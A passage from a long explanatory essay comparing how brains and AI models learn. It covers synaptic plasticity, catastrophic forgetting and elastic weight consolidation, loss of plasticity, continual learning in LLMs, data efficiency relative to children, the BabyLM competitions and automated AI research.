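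A third signal can also bridge the delay. Suppose that activity leaves a temporary chemical mark *e* on a synapse, called an eligibility trace, which fades within a few seconds. If a signal *M*, such as a release of dopamine, arrives in time, the synapse changes by

Δ*w* = *η* · *M* · *e*

Activity marks a synapse for change, and synapses without the mark stay as they were. In slices of mouse brain, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine enlarged active synapses only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. Since dopamine neurons appear to signal the temporal-difference error, a rule like this could strengthen the synapses that were active just before a pleasant surprise.

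Inhibitory neurons control when synapses can change. In the cortex, somatostatin neurons normally damp the dendrites where much of the input arrives. Signals linked to reward or attention excite another type, VIP neurons, which silence the somatostatin neurons and so briefly allow synapses to change.

### Consolidation

Consolidation makes new, fragile memories last. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and recall his childhood, but he formed almost no new memories of events for the rest of his life. He did get better at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised, so some kinds of learning don't need the hippocampus.

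In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain would need two learning systems. The cortex learns slowly and uses the same neurons for many memories, which helps it find general patterns. If it learned quickly, new memories would overwrite old ones. The hippocampus learns quickly and gives each event its own small group of neurons, so memories interfere less. It then replays these memories, largely during sleep, and the cortex gradually absorbs them alongside older ones. This fits Molaison's case and the recordings of replay in sleeping rats. But Etter notes that the exact role of replay remains unknown, and that animals also replay experiences while awake, perhaps to help them choose what to do next.

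### Credit assignment in the brain

None of this solves the problem of credit assignment, and dopamine alone would be a poor guide to which synapses to change. If a thousand synapses each vary slightly at random while an animal tries something, and dopamine follows when the attempt goes well, the other 999 synapses hide the effect of any one of them. Only an average over many attempts would reveal it, and the number of attempts needed grows with the number of synapses.

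Brains must therefore have more specific signals, or wiring that simplifies the problem. One proposal, Burstprop, relies on the fact that neurons fire both single spikes and rapid bursts, and that bursts change synapses more. In the model, feedback from higher areas makes a neuron's bursts more or less frequent, which gives each neuron its own error signal. Etter reports that simulated networks of hundreds of neurons learned to read handwritten digits about as well this way as with backpropagation. Bursts could therefore guide learning, but nobody has shown that they do so in a real cortex. To test this, researchers would have to find the error signals in a living animal, match them to changes at particular synapses, and show that blocking the signals stops the learning.

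### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of a skill when a network trains on something else. It happens because the same weights serve many skills. Training on task B moves each weight in whichever direction helps with B, even if task A, learned earlier, depends on that weight. Mixing examples of both tasks prevents this, but the amount of old data to store and replay grows with the number of tasks.

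Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took a different idea from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines on its dendrites, where synapses sit, grow larger. They stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things, and if experimenters erase them, the mouse loses the skill. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives artificial weights similar protection. After training on task A, it estimates how much each weight matters to A, then trains on task B with the loss

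*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗_A,ᵢ)²

Here *L*_B is the loss on task B alone, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θ∗_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect A. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much the network's answers on task A change when weight *i* changes slightly. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and it is stiffest for the weights whose changes would most harm performance on task A.

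The penalty comes from Bayes's rule. Given the data from task A, some weight settings are more probable than others. EWC approximates this probability distribution with a bell curve that is narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The curve becomes the starting assumption for task B, and its negative logarithm is the sum of squares in the formula.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, with *F*₁ = 9 and *F*₂ = 1. Task B needs only that the weights add up to 4. Plain gradient descent moves both equally, to 2 and 2. Near its minimum, the loss on task A rises by about half the sum of each *F* times the squared change, which is ½(9 × 1² + 1 × 1²) = 5. With a small λ, EWC also solves task B but settles very close to 1.2 and 2.8, the solution with the lowest penalty. The loss on A then rises by only ½(9 × 0.2² + 1 × 1.8²) = 1.8. Penalizing changes to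 both weights equally would have led to 2 and 2. If *F*₂ were also 9, EWC would do no better than plain training, because neither weight could change much without substantially raising the loss on A. A network of fixed size faces the same problem as it learns more unrelated tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with the pixels of every image shuffled in the same way, then on the same digits with a series of new shuffles. Ordinary training ruined performance on earlier shuffles. Pulling every weight toward its old value with equal strength reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning new shuffles properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls harder on the weights that matter most to earlier tasks, let the network learn new shuffles and retain old ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring it so that 10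 meant at least human level on all of them. With ordinary training, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC it learned several, although it also had a module to recognise which game it was playing and a store of recent play for each game. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly impairs learning of new tasks.

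### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this on a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 images to distinguish two categories of photograph, drawn from a set of 1,000. Later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones, so falling scores meant that the network was learning less well. The table gives the results of this test, called Continual ImageNet, and of three others.

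| Test | What changes | Standard training | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet | A new pair of categories in each task | Up to 88% correct early on; close to or below a simple linear network by task 2,000 | Did best of all methods and kept its plasticity |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Five more categories at a time, up to 100 | Ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch | No loss of plasticity |
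| Simulated walking ant | Friction, every 2 million steps | Walked worse and worse after the first change | Little or no loss |
| The same ant with constant friction | Only the ant's own behaviour | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed | Still improving at 50 million steps |

As the networks lost plasticity, many of their units became dormant, giving almost no output for any input. Continual backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation with occasional replacement of such units. It keeps a running score *u* of how much each unit contributes:

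*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 · |*h*| · Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output, and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units start with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects them from replacement for a period. In the CIFAR-100 test, it replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

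Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a continual supply of randomness as well as gradient descent. Their own results leave some doubt, because a network without any added randomness kept improving on Continual ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks when training also pulled every weight slightly towards zero. This worked less well for the network controlling the ant, whose weights became too small for it to settle on good behaviour. The brain constantly loses and replaces synapses, and Etter mentions that imitating this turnover reduces loss of plasticity in artificial networks.

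Researchers still disagree about why artificial neural networks lose plasticity. *SingularClip* (2026) lists several possible causes, including dormant units, gradients left over from earlier tasks that conflict with the current one, and weights that grow until each update makes little relative difference. *FIRE* (2026) lists remedies including partial resets and penalties that keep weights near their starting values. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found the problem less serious when the environment changes gradually, as an animal's surroundings often do.

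LLMs are not immune. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) at each turn. They periodically measured how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. At first, practice on other languages helped, but every model eventually got worse, including the largest, with 314 million weights. The decline began after about

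*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · *P*^0.8269

turns, where *P* is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model therefore postpones the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, which fits earlier findings by others, and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. With a trillion weights, the figure would be about 540 trillion tokens, although that extends the formula to a model 3,000 times larger than any tested. The effect was also small enough that differences between languages often hid it. For the largest models, forgetting looks like the more urgent problem.

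### Learning after release

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM with frozen weights to a person with Molaison's kind of amnesia. Such a model can still pick up a task from a few examples in its context window, the text it can process at once. The largest windows hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. Saved notes work well for facts, such as a user's name, but much of a skill is hard to write down.

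Developers can also add a small set of weights to a frozen model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they leave the original matrix *W* alone and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while *B* and *A* with a rank of 8 together contain 65,536. Normally, *B* and *A* have to be trained for each new document or task, which takes time. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a second network that reads a document and produces these weights in under a second. They trained it so that an LLM using the weights, without the document in its prompt, answers like a copy that has the document in its prompt. On one reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of its score with the document in its prompt. The usual method took over 100 seconds per document and scored lower.

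Doc-to-LoRA is still closer to storing compressed notes than to learning a subject. The rank of the added matrices grows with the length of the text, by 8 for every 8,000 tokens in the main experiments. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the adapted model may answer every later question as if it were about the document.

In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, but the blocks that store most long-term knowledge stay fixed after training. Nested Learning, by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, introduces a network design called Hope, in which a series of blocks update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while slow blocks retain knowledge longer and can restore some of what was lost. Brain rhythms partly inspired the design, but the parallel is loose, because the frequency of a brain wave is not the rate at which synapses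 change.

In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in the context. An ordinary LLM lost most of its gains when it learned them in sequence. Hope, with three added levels of memory, almost matched the ordinary LLM's results from learning each language separately. But two languages are far less than a person learns over a working life. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He wants a system that collects its own training data and works out what problem it is solving. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed something similar in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. Their system would have a controller to select when to learn by watching and when by acting,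 as toddlers seem to do. Engineers currently make most of those decisions.

Some of the gap between brains and released models is a choice, because developers also have reasons to keep weights frozen. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the engineer Gabe Goodhart argues that static weights build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model changes.

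### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AGI that would learn as the brain does, thinks larger context windows and better notes leave most of the problem of continual learning unsolved. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His examples of real continual learning include a person learning over a twenty-year career and DeepMind's Atari program, the Deep Q-network (DQN), which started with random weights and became an expert at many games without seeing an expert play.

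Suppose a transformer is trained to predict a DQN's next move as the DQN improves at Breakout over a million rounds, and then plays the game with its weights frozen. It might imitate the DQN well at a particular level of skill. But to imitate the DQN's improvement, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight updates without changing its own weights. An ideal learner that could search every possible program would find the DQN's learning algorithm. Training a transformer only finds the transformer that comes closest, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that one to contain another large learning algorithm. He concludes that the only practical way to get the results of a long learning process is to run it.

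Byrnes applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has described future AI. He imagines sealing such a country off for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. Human geniuses would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, while LLMs with frozen weights would have to keep all such work in their context windows, with each field building on the last. Byrnes doubts that an LLM could understand and extend even one wholly unfamiliar field given a textbook in its context. He also points out that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. He does not intend this to show that LLMs are unintelligent or can't lead to superintelligence.

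### Replies from context, retraining and new weights

Byrnes's limit is practical. With enough room for notes, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, including simulating a learning algorithm. Whether training would produce such a transformer is uncertain, and the evidence so far is small in scale. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that learning in context can imitate a few steps of gradient descent. The same year, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other agents improving at simple tasks. It then improved at new tasks of the same kind with its weights frozen. Byrnes hesitates to take that result at face value, and in any case the new tasks closely resembled the old ones.

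Frozen models may also need less new learning than people do, because they start out knowing so much. Genewein and colleagues list a case in which AI agents translated a large program over two weeks, which shows that agents can keep a long project going. But their training data includes a lot of programming, so this case doesn't test Byrnes's claim about unfamiliar fields.

Retraining is a stronger reply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies have to train models on one skill after another because the models can't learn on the job. One of his examples is a biologist who has to recognise a type of cell on slides prepared her laboratory's way. Building a training programme for each such task would cost more than it is worth. A reader replied that learning should be judged across a whole organisation of AI agents. Tens of thousands of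 copies could work, notice where they fail, build training tasks and update the model they share. The organisation might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn the job sooner. The reader named winning a war as an exception, because the copies can't gain experience by fighting a thousand separate wars.

Byrnes can accept all this, because his argument concerns models whose weights stay fixed, and retraining changes the weights. But it makes the sealed datacentre a weaker objection to LLMs, since the datacentre contains the computers needed to retrain them. The LLMs would still need a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, which is easier in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in philosophy, where no such test exists.

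Byrnes denies that Doc-to-LoRA, a method that updates weights quickly, is real continual learning. The published tests support him so far, because they show a model absorbing documents, while his standard requires a model to keep learning new skills that build on earlier ones for years. Hope comes closer because its memory is part of the network, but its tests were also short.

### Plasticity and self-improvement

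Let θ stand for everything a learner has learned so far, and *U* for the method by which experience changes it:

θ_new = *U*(θ_old, experience)

Plasticity changes θ, whereas self-improvement in Good's sense changes *U* or builds a successor that learns or thinks better. A violinist with twenty years of practice has very different synapses from a beginner's, but both players' synapses change by much the same rules. Effective study habits help people use those rules well. The brain also adjusts its own plasticity, for instance by making some skills easier to learn in childhood, but only within limits that evolution set.

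Even the most dramatic cases of plasticity restore ordinary human abilities without exceeding them. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy. The remaining half takes over much of the other half's work, and Behrouz and colleagues note that such children can grow up to lead largely normal lives. People have barely begun to improve the brain's own learning method. The closest they have come to Good's idea is building AI, which is a different kind of successor.

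Human plasticity is therefore no precedent for an intelligence explosion. A learner with a fixed method of learning can improve enormously and then level off, as most experts do. Conversely, a model with frozen weights could contribute to an explosion by designing a better model. Patel finds it very implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. This may be difficult, but designers can create abilities they lack themselves, as they did with aeroplanes.

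Some recent systems fall between plasticity and self-improvement. Parts of Hope compute their own learning rates, so *U* changes a little, though only in ways its designers allowed. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports an experiment by Jiajun Fan's team in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures at mathematics. It found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern by deliberately editing its weights, θ, without gradient descent. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen. For the improvement to compound as Good imagined, each edit would also have to make the model better at finding the next one, and better scores in mathematics don't establish that.

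### When copies pool what they learn

No two brains have the same wiring, so nobody can copy a learned synapse from one person to another. Teachers have to put what they know into words, and students have to practise it for themselves. Copies of an artificial network start with identical weights, so a change to one weight means the same thing in every copy. If *K* copies learn in step from equal amounts of experience, they can average their gradients:

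∇*L* = (1/*K*) Σₖ ∇*L*ₖ

If copies of a model average their gradients, the result is exactly the gradient for all their experience together. Developers already use this method to train one model on thousands of chips. It stops being exact if the copies learn separately for months, because each changes its weights differently, and averaging the weights can damage what the copies learned. A shared model could instead train on records of what all the copies did, as long as it didn't forget older skills.

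Patel describes a suggestion by Beren Millidge, who also worked on the study of plasticity in language models. Agents would do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. If this worked, one agent could learn a trade and every later copy would already know it, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it from the beginning.

Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might teach the shared model a great deal, and the next thousand less. As an illustration, if errors fell in proportion to *n*^−0.1, where *n* is the number of copies, ten copies would make 21% fewer errors than one, and a million copies 75% fewer. Some experience also takes time, however many copies there are. A thousand agents can gather a thousand days of experience in one day, but they can't find out that day how a three-year project ends. Pooling can also spread mistakes,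 because a bad habit in the shared model reaches every copy.

Pooling by itself doesn't change the learning method, but it would directly speed up AI progress if the work the copies learned from included AI research. Even so, Patel doesn't expect the first company with a continual learner to get far ahead of its rivals. He thinks early versions will work only partly, and that other companies will soon figure out how to reproduce them.

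## Learning from little data

Pooling experience helps AI systems partly because they need so much of it. A learner is more data-efficient the less experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. If learners A and B need *N*_A and *N*_B examples to reach some level, A is *N*_B/*N*_A times as data-efficient as B at that level. This ratio is meaningful only if both learners reach the same skill and their experience is measured in the same units, and comparisons between children and language models usually meet neither condition.

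### How many words a child hears

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that a child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month. Children hear about a tenth of that in places where adults speak to them much less. The table's range for recent models comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site.

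| Learner | Words or tokens of language |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million |
| Literate 20-year-old | Up to about 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Leading recent models | Tens to hundreds of trillions |

The essay estimates that an adult has heard and read about 200 million words in total, assuming a rate of 2,000 words an hour. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has received 150,000 times as much language as that adult, and five million times as much as the five-year-old who hears little speech.

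Children and LLMs end up with different skills, so neither number is a ratio of data efficiency. A five-year-old can pick up a new board game from a short explanation. An LLM can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, which nobody could learn in a lifetime. Some of its trillions of training tokens went toward that breadth.

Returns to data also diminish. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the loss of language models with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens:

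*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*E* is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text, and *A* and *B* are constants. Ten times as much text shrinks only the last term, and only by about half. Much of the text in a large training run therefore produces only small, late improvements, and a model that only had to match a child could manage with less. But if breadth and diminishing returns together explained a factor of 1,000, a 150-fold gap would still remain. Frank also expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, since adults pass most of the tests people give to LLMs after exposure to far less language.

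### Sight, hearing and touch

Yann LeCun, whose company AMI builds models that learn from video, thinks the comparison should count visual input. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet and everything a four-year-old has seen each come to about 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. If the roughly 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves each carry about one byte per second, the total is 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. Thirty trillion tokens at four bytes each also come to 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, so by this count there is no gap. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 essay, makes a similar case for three-year-olds.

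Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though, since a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in over 100 million of them. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a learner can find structure only where some parts of the data predict others.

Blind children are a better test. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When told to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still. Erin Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that blind toddlers' vocabularies are on average about half a year behind those of sighted children, a small delay for such a large loss of input. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* guesses that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a blind four-year-old has received only about 10^12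 bytes, and the gap is again about a hundredfold.

Deaf children whose parents sign learn to sign at about the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. In Nicaragua, deaf children who first came together in schools in the late 1970s shared no sign language and created one. However, deaf children who aren't exposed to a language they can perceive until late childhood often never fully master grammar. Children evidently need some language and contact with the world, but they don't need any particular sense. Touching things, moving them and getting responses from people may matter more than how much data they take in.

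Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues also trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on the head of a child called Sam, about 1% of his waking life between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to Scientific American, they paired still frames with transcribed speech and tested whether the model could match words to pictures. It chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that a fairly general learner can get the meanings of some nouns from very little data, though the model could do far less than Sam could at two.

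A newer challenge, EgoBabyVLM, uses about 1,000 hours of such video. Current models do worse than expected on this untidy footage, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report on the project, *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*. But 1,000 hours is only about 6% of a four-year-old's waking life, and a camera can't pick things up. The result is evidence against the idea that present methods need only a child's view of the world, though more of the child's experience might still help.

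### Evolution as earlier training

Children may also get a head start from their genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the genome over generations and learning adjusts synapses within one life. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops, so a fair comparison with a child would also count the experience of the child's ancestors.

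The size of the genome limits how far this reply can go. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities and so worth 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits or 0.75 gigabytes. To name one neuron among 10^11 takes

log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits

so a list of the targets of 10^14 synapses would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even before any information about the strength of each synapse. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A list of its connections would take about 8 kilobytes, which fits easily into its DNA.

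The human genome is too small for evolution to have done for the brain what pretraining does for an LLM. A network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much as the genome. Much human DNA also isn't specific to the brain, since cells must get energy, repair themselves and divide. The genome can, however, contain rules for which kinds of neuron connect to which, how synapses change, and what the animal should want. A short rule can produce a lot of structure if development applies it millions of times, as it may do with the repeating circuits of the cortex.

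Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave every unit a short label and trained a small "genome" network to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joins. The small network could then generate all the weights of a much larger one. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the team works, networks built this way recognised images almost as well as leading AI before any training of their own, and did well at video games such as Space Invaders. Innate skill can evidently survive heavy compression. But the small network first needed a lot of training, which corresponds to evolution, so only later generations of networks need less.

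Some human abilities are also too new for evolution to have shaped the brain for them. Writing is about 5,000 years old and calculus under 400, yet teenagers learn calculus from one textbook and a few hundred exercises. Whatever evolution contributed to learning must therefore help with subjects our ancestors never encountered.

### Innate reward signals

Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers have neglected loss functions. Most LLM pretraining uses a single simple one, whereas evolution may have contributed many, for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood, that together act as a curriculum.

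Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to an artificial network with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses the steering subsystem to explain how a human and a squirrel can have roughly similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things.

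The difficulty is that evolution couldn't know what an individual would learn. No gene can refer to the word "spider". Byrnes's answer is that some neurons learn to predict the innate signals. Let *z* be the list of features active in the cortex, from simple shapes to abstract ideas, and let *s* be 1 if an innate flinch follows a moment later and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor with weights *w* makes a guess *p* between 0 and 1 and corrects itself:

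*p* = *f*(*w* · *z*)

Δ*w* = *η* (*s* − *p*) *z*

A crude innate circuit makes a child flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. The predictor learns which cortical features were active just before the flinch, including those that represent spiders. Once the child knows the word, hearing "there's a spider on your back" activates the same features, and the predictor triggers alarm even though the child sees no spider. The same arrangement could turn an innate liking for friendly faces into a liking for particular friends, or a wish for approval into caring about a physics teacher's opinion.

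Such signals could save data by changing what a child attends to. A baby drawn to faces and voices, and later to whatever its parents are looking at, spends its time on the people most able to teach it. The genome would also have room for these innate signals. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand lines of 60 characters each would use less than a ten-thousandth of the genome's capacity.

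Some evidence suggests that innate wiring helps the cortex learn efficiently. Researchers including Fei Chen and Evan Macosko have catalogued the cell types of the mouse brain, and Marblestone reports that the steering regions contain far more varied and specialised types than the cortex does. He takes this as a sign of innate wiring, because neurons that must find particular partners without learning need distinctive molecules on their surfaces. But an animal would also need specialised cells to control hunger, temperature and hormones, even if they didn't help its cortex learn efficiently. Behaviour also offers some support. Zador notes that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first encounter them.

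None of this measures how much data the signals save, and Marblestone calls the theory very speculative. It also explains learning in childhood better than learning in adulthood. A drive to watch faces may help a toddler learn to talk, but it is less clear how it would help a forty-year-old engineer learn a new programming language from a short manual. Byrnes's supporters could answer that curiosity is also an innate reward, or that adults build on what they learned as children.

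Several experimental results could count heavily against the theory. Young animals might still learn at the normal rate after researchers silence particular steering signals without making the animals ill or inattentive. Artificial learners given a rich set of innate-style rewards might need as much data as learners without them. A detailed map of the cortex might reveal a great deal of specific wiring present before any experience. Or a network trained on a child's experience by simple prediction might match the child, which would show that special rewards are unnecessary.

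### The BabyLM competitions

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, limits the amount of training data and compares the skills of the resulting models. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total text a model trains on, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the track's data.

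Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little data. The BLiMP benchmark tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens.

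Better methods also raised scores. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. In 2025 its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks with 100 million words, while a plain GPT-2 design averaged 55.4. The best new entry in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in missing words, concentrating on those it found hardest to predict. It reached 58.3, beating the plain GPT-2 design even though it had a tenth of the data. This is progress, but a tenfold gain in data efficiency is only a little over three doublings, and closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 17. None of the new 2025 entries in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT. Ordering the text from easy to hard was again popular, but again did less well than changing the design or the training objective.

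Models trained on so little data don't reliably learn from context, the skill that makes children look so efficient. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the competition entries by giving them instructions or examples in a prompt, but had to keep training them separately for each task. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for learning from context appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Adding pictures hasn't helped much so far. No entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024 or 2025, though the organisers suspect that the track's design was partly the cause.

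The fourth round of BabyLM, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). On 8 September, the model with the highest score in the 10-million-word track was one developed by Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research by itself. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system read the literature, designed methods, ran experiments and used the findings to improve its next model. Its overall score rose from 42.02 to 42.25, while the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The leading models scored between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing gives 37.5.

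In the larger track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5 on a test of basic world knowledge, where random guessing would score 50. This was the highest score at the time. So models can learn the form of a language from roughly as many words as a child encounters, but they learn much less about the world.

Some recent gains also complicate the comparison with children. *Qwenfant*, a 2026 multilingual entry, improved on its baseline by using an LLM to summarise and translate the training text. The small model was trained on few words, but an LLM trained on far more produced them. Children similarly benefit from the experience of parents and teachers, which isn't included in the child's word count.

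### Companies that want brain-level efficiency

Some researchers think small improvements to current methods won't be enough. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up with $180 million in funding, wants models to learn "without ingesting half the internet", according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It is exploring new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. In TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, its founders describe their approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is also seeking designs that need much less data.

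Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. That is close to the ratio of the words a model trains on to the words a person encounters, so it has the same weaknesses. It doesn't account for what people get from their senses and from evolution, or for the breadth of what models learn. Even if the estimate is far too high, a hundredfold gain would be valuable in robotics, where every hour of experience costs money.

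### Fast and slow experience

Self-improvement depends on how much time and money it takes to get the data. A model that solves a certain kind of problem with probability *p* needs about 1/*p* attempts to produce one correct solution. If *p* is one in a thousand and a computer can check the answers, developers can run a thousand attempts in parallel, keep the solution that works and train the model on it. *The Data Black Hole* describes reinforcement learning in these terms, as a way of turning computing power into data. A person might practise the same problem only once or twice, but in programming and mathematics a model's failed attempts use up only computation.

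The method stops working when *p* is close to zero, because there are almost no successes to learn from. The essay argues that developers make up for this by paying experts to write examples and marking schemes for one skill after another, and that better data of this kind explains more of AI's recent progress than better learning does. If that is right, an AI system entering a field with no experts and no checker would be at a serious disadvantage.

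Slow feedback is harder to buy. If learning takes *r* rounds, each dependent on the results of the last, and a round lasts a time *t*, the whole process takes at least

*T* = *r* · *t*

however many copies take part. Ten thousand rounds of writing and testing a program, at a minute each, take a week. A farmer sees about forty harvests in a working life and becomes an expert. A learner that needed ten thousand harvests in succession would never finish. An accurate simulation would remove the wait, although people need real harvests to find out whether the simulation is accurate.

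A small AI training run takes hours and produces a score that a computer can check, so AI systems can practise on thousands of them. The largest runs take months and cost so much that even a leading company carries out only a few a year. Human researchers develop judgement about these large runs from a handful of cases, helped by formulas such as Hoffmann's that extrapolate from small runs. If an AI needed thousands of large runs to develop the same judgement, that need would hold back its research into learning from less data.

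Data efficiency is convenient to study with automated research, because a model that reads 10 million words takes little compute to train. Qiushi Engine's gain of 0.23 points was small, but it came from a loop that can run again without waiting for people. Its discoveries may or may not help a model that reads trillions of words, and testing them properly would take a slow, expensive training run.

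## How much computing the brain does

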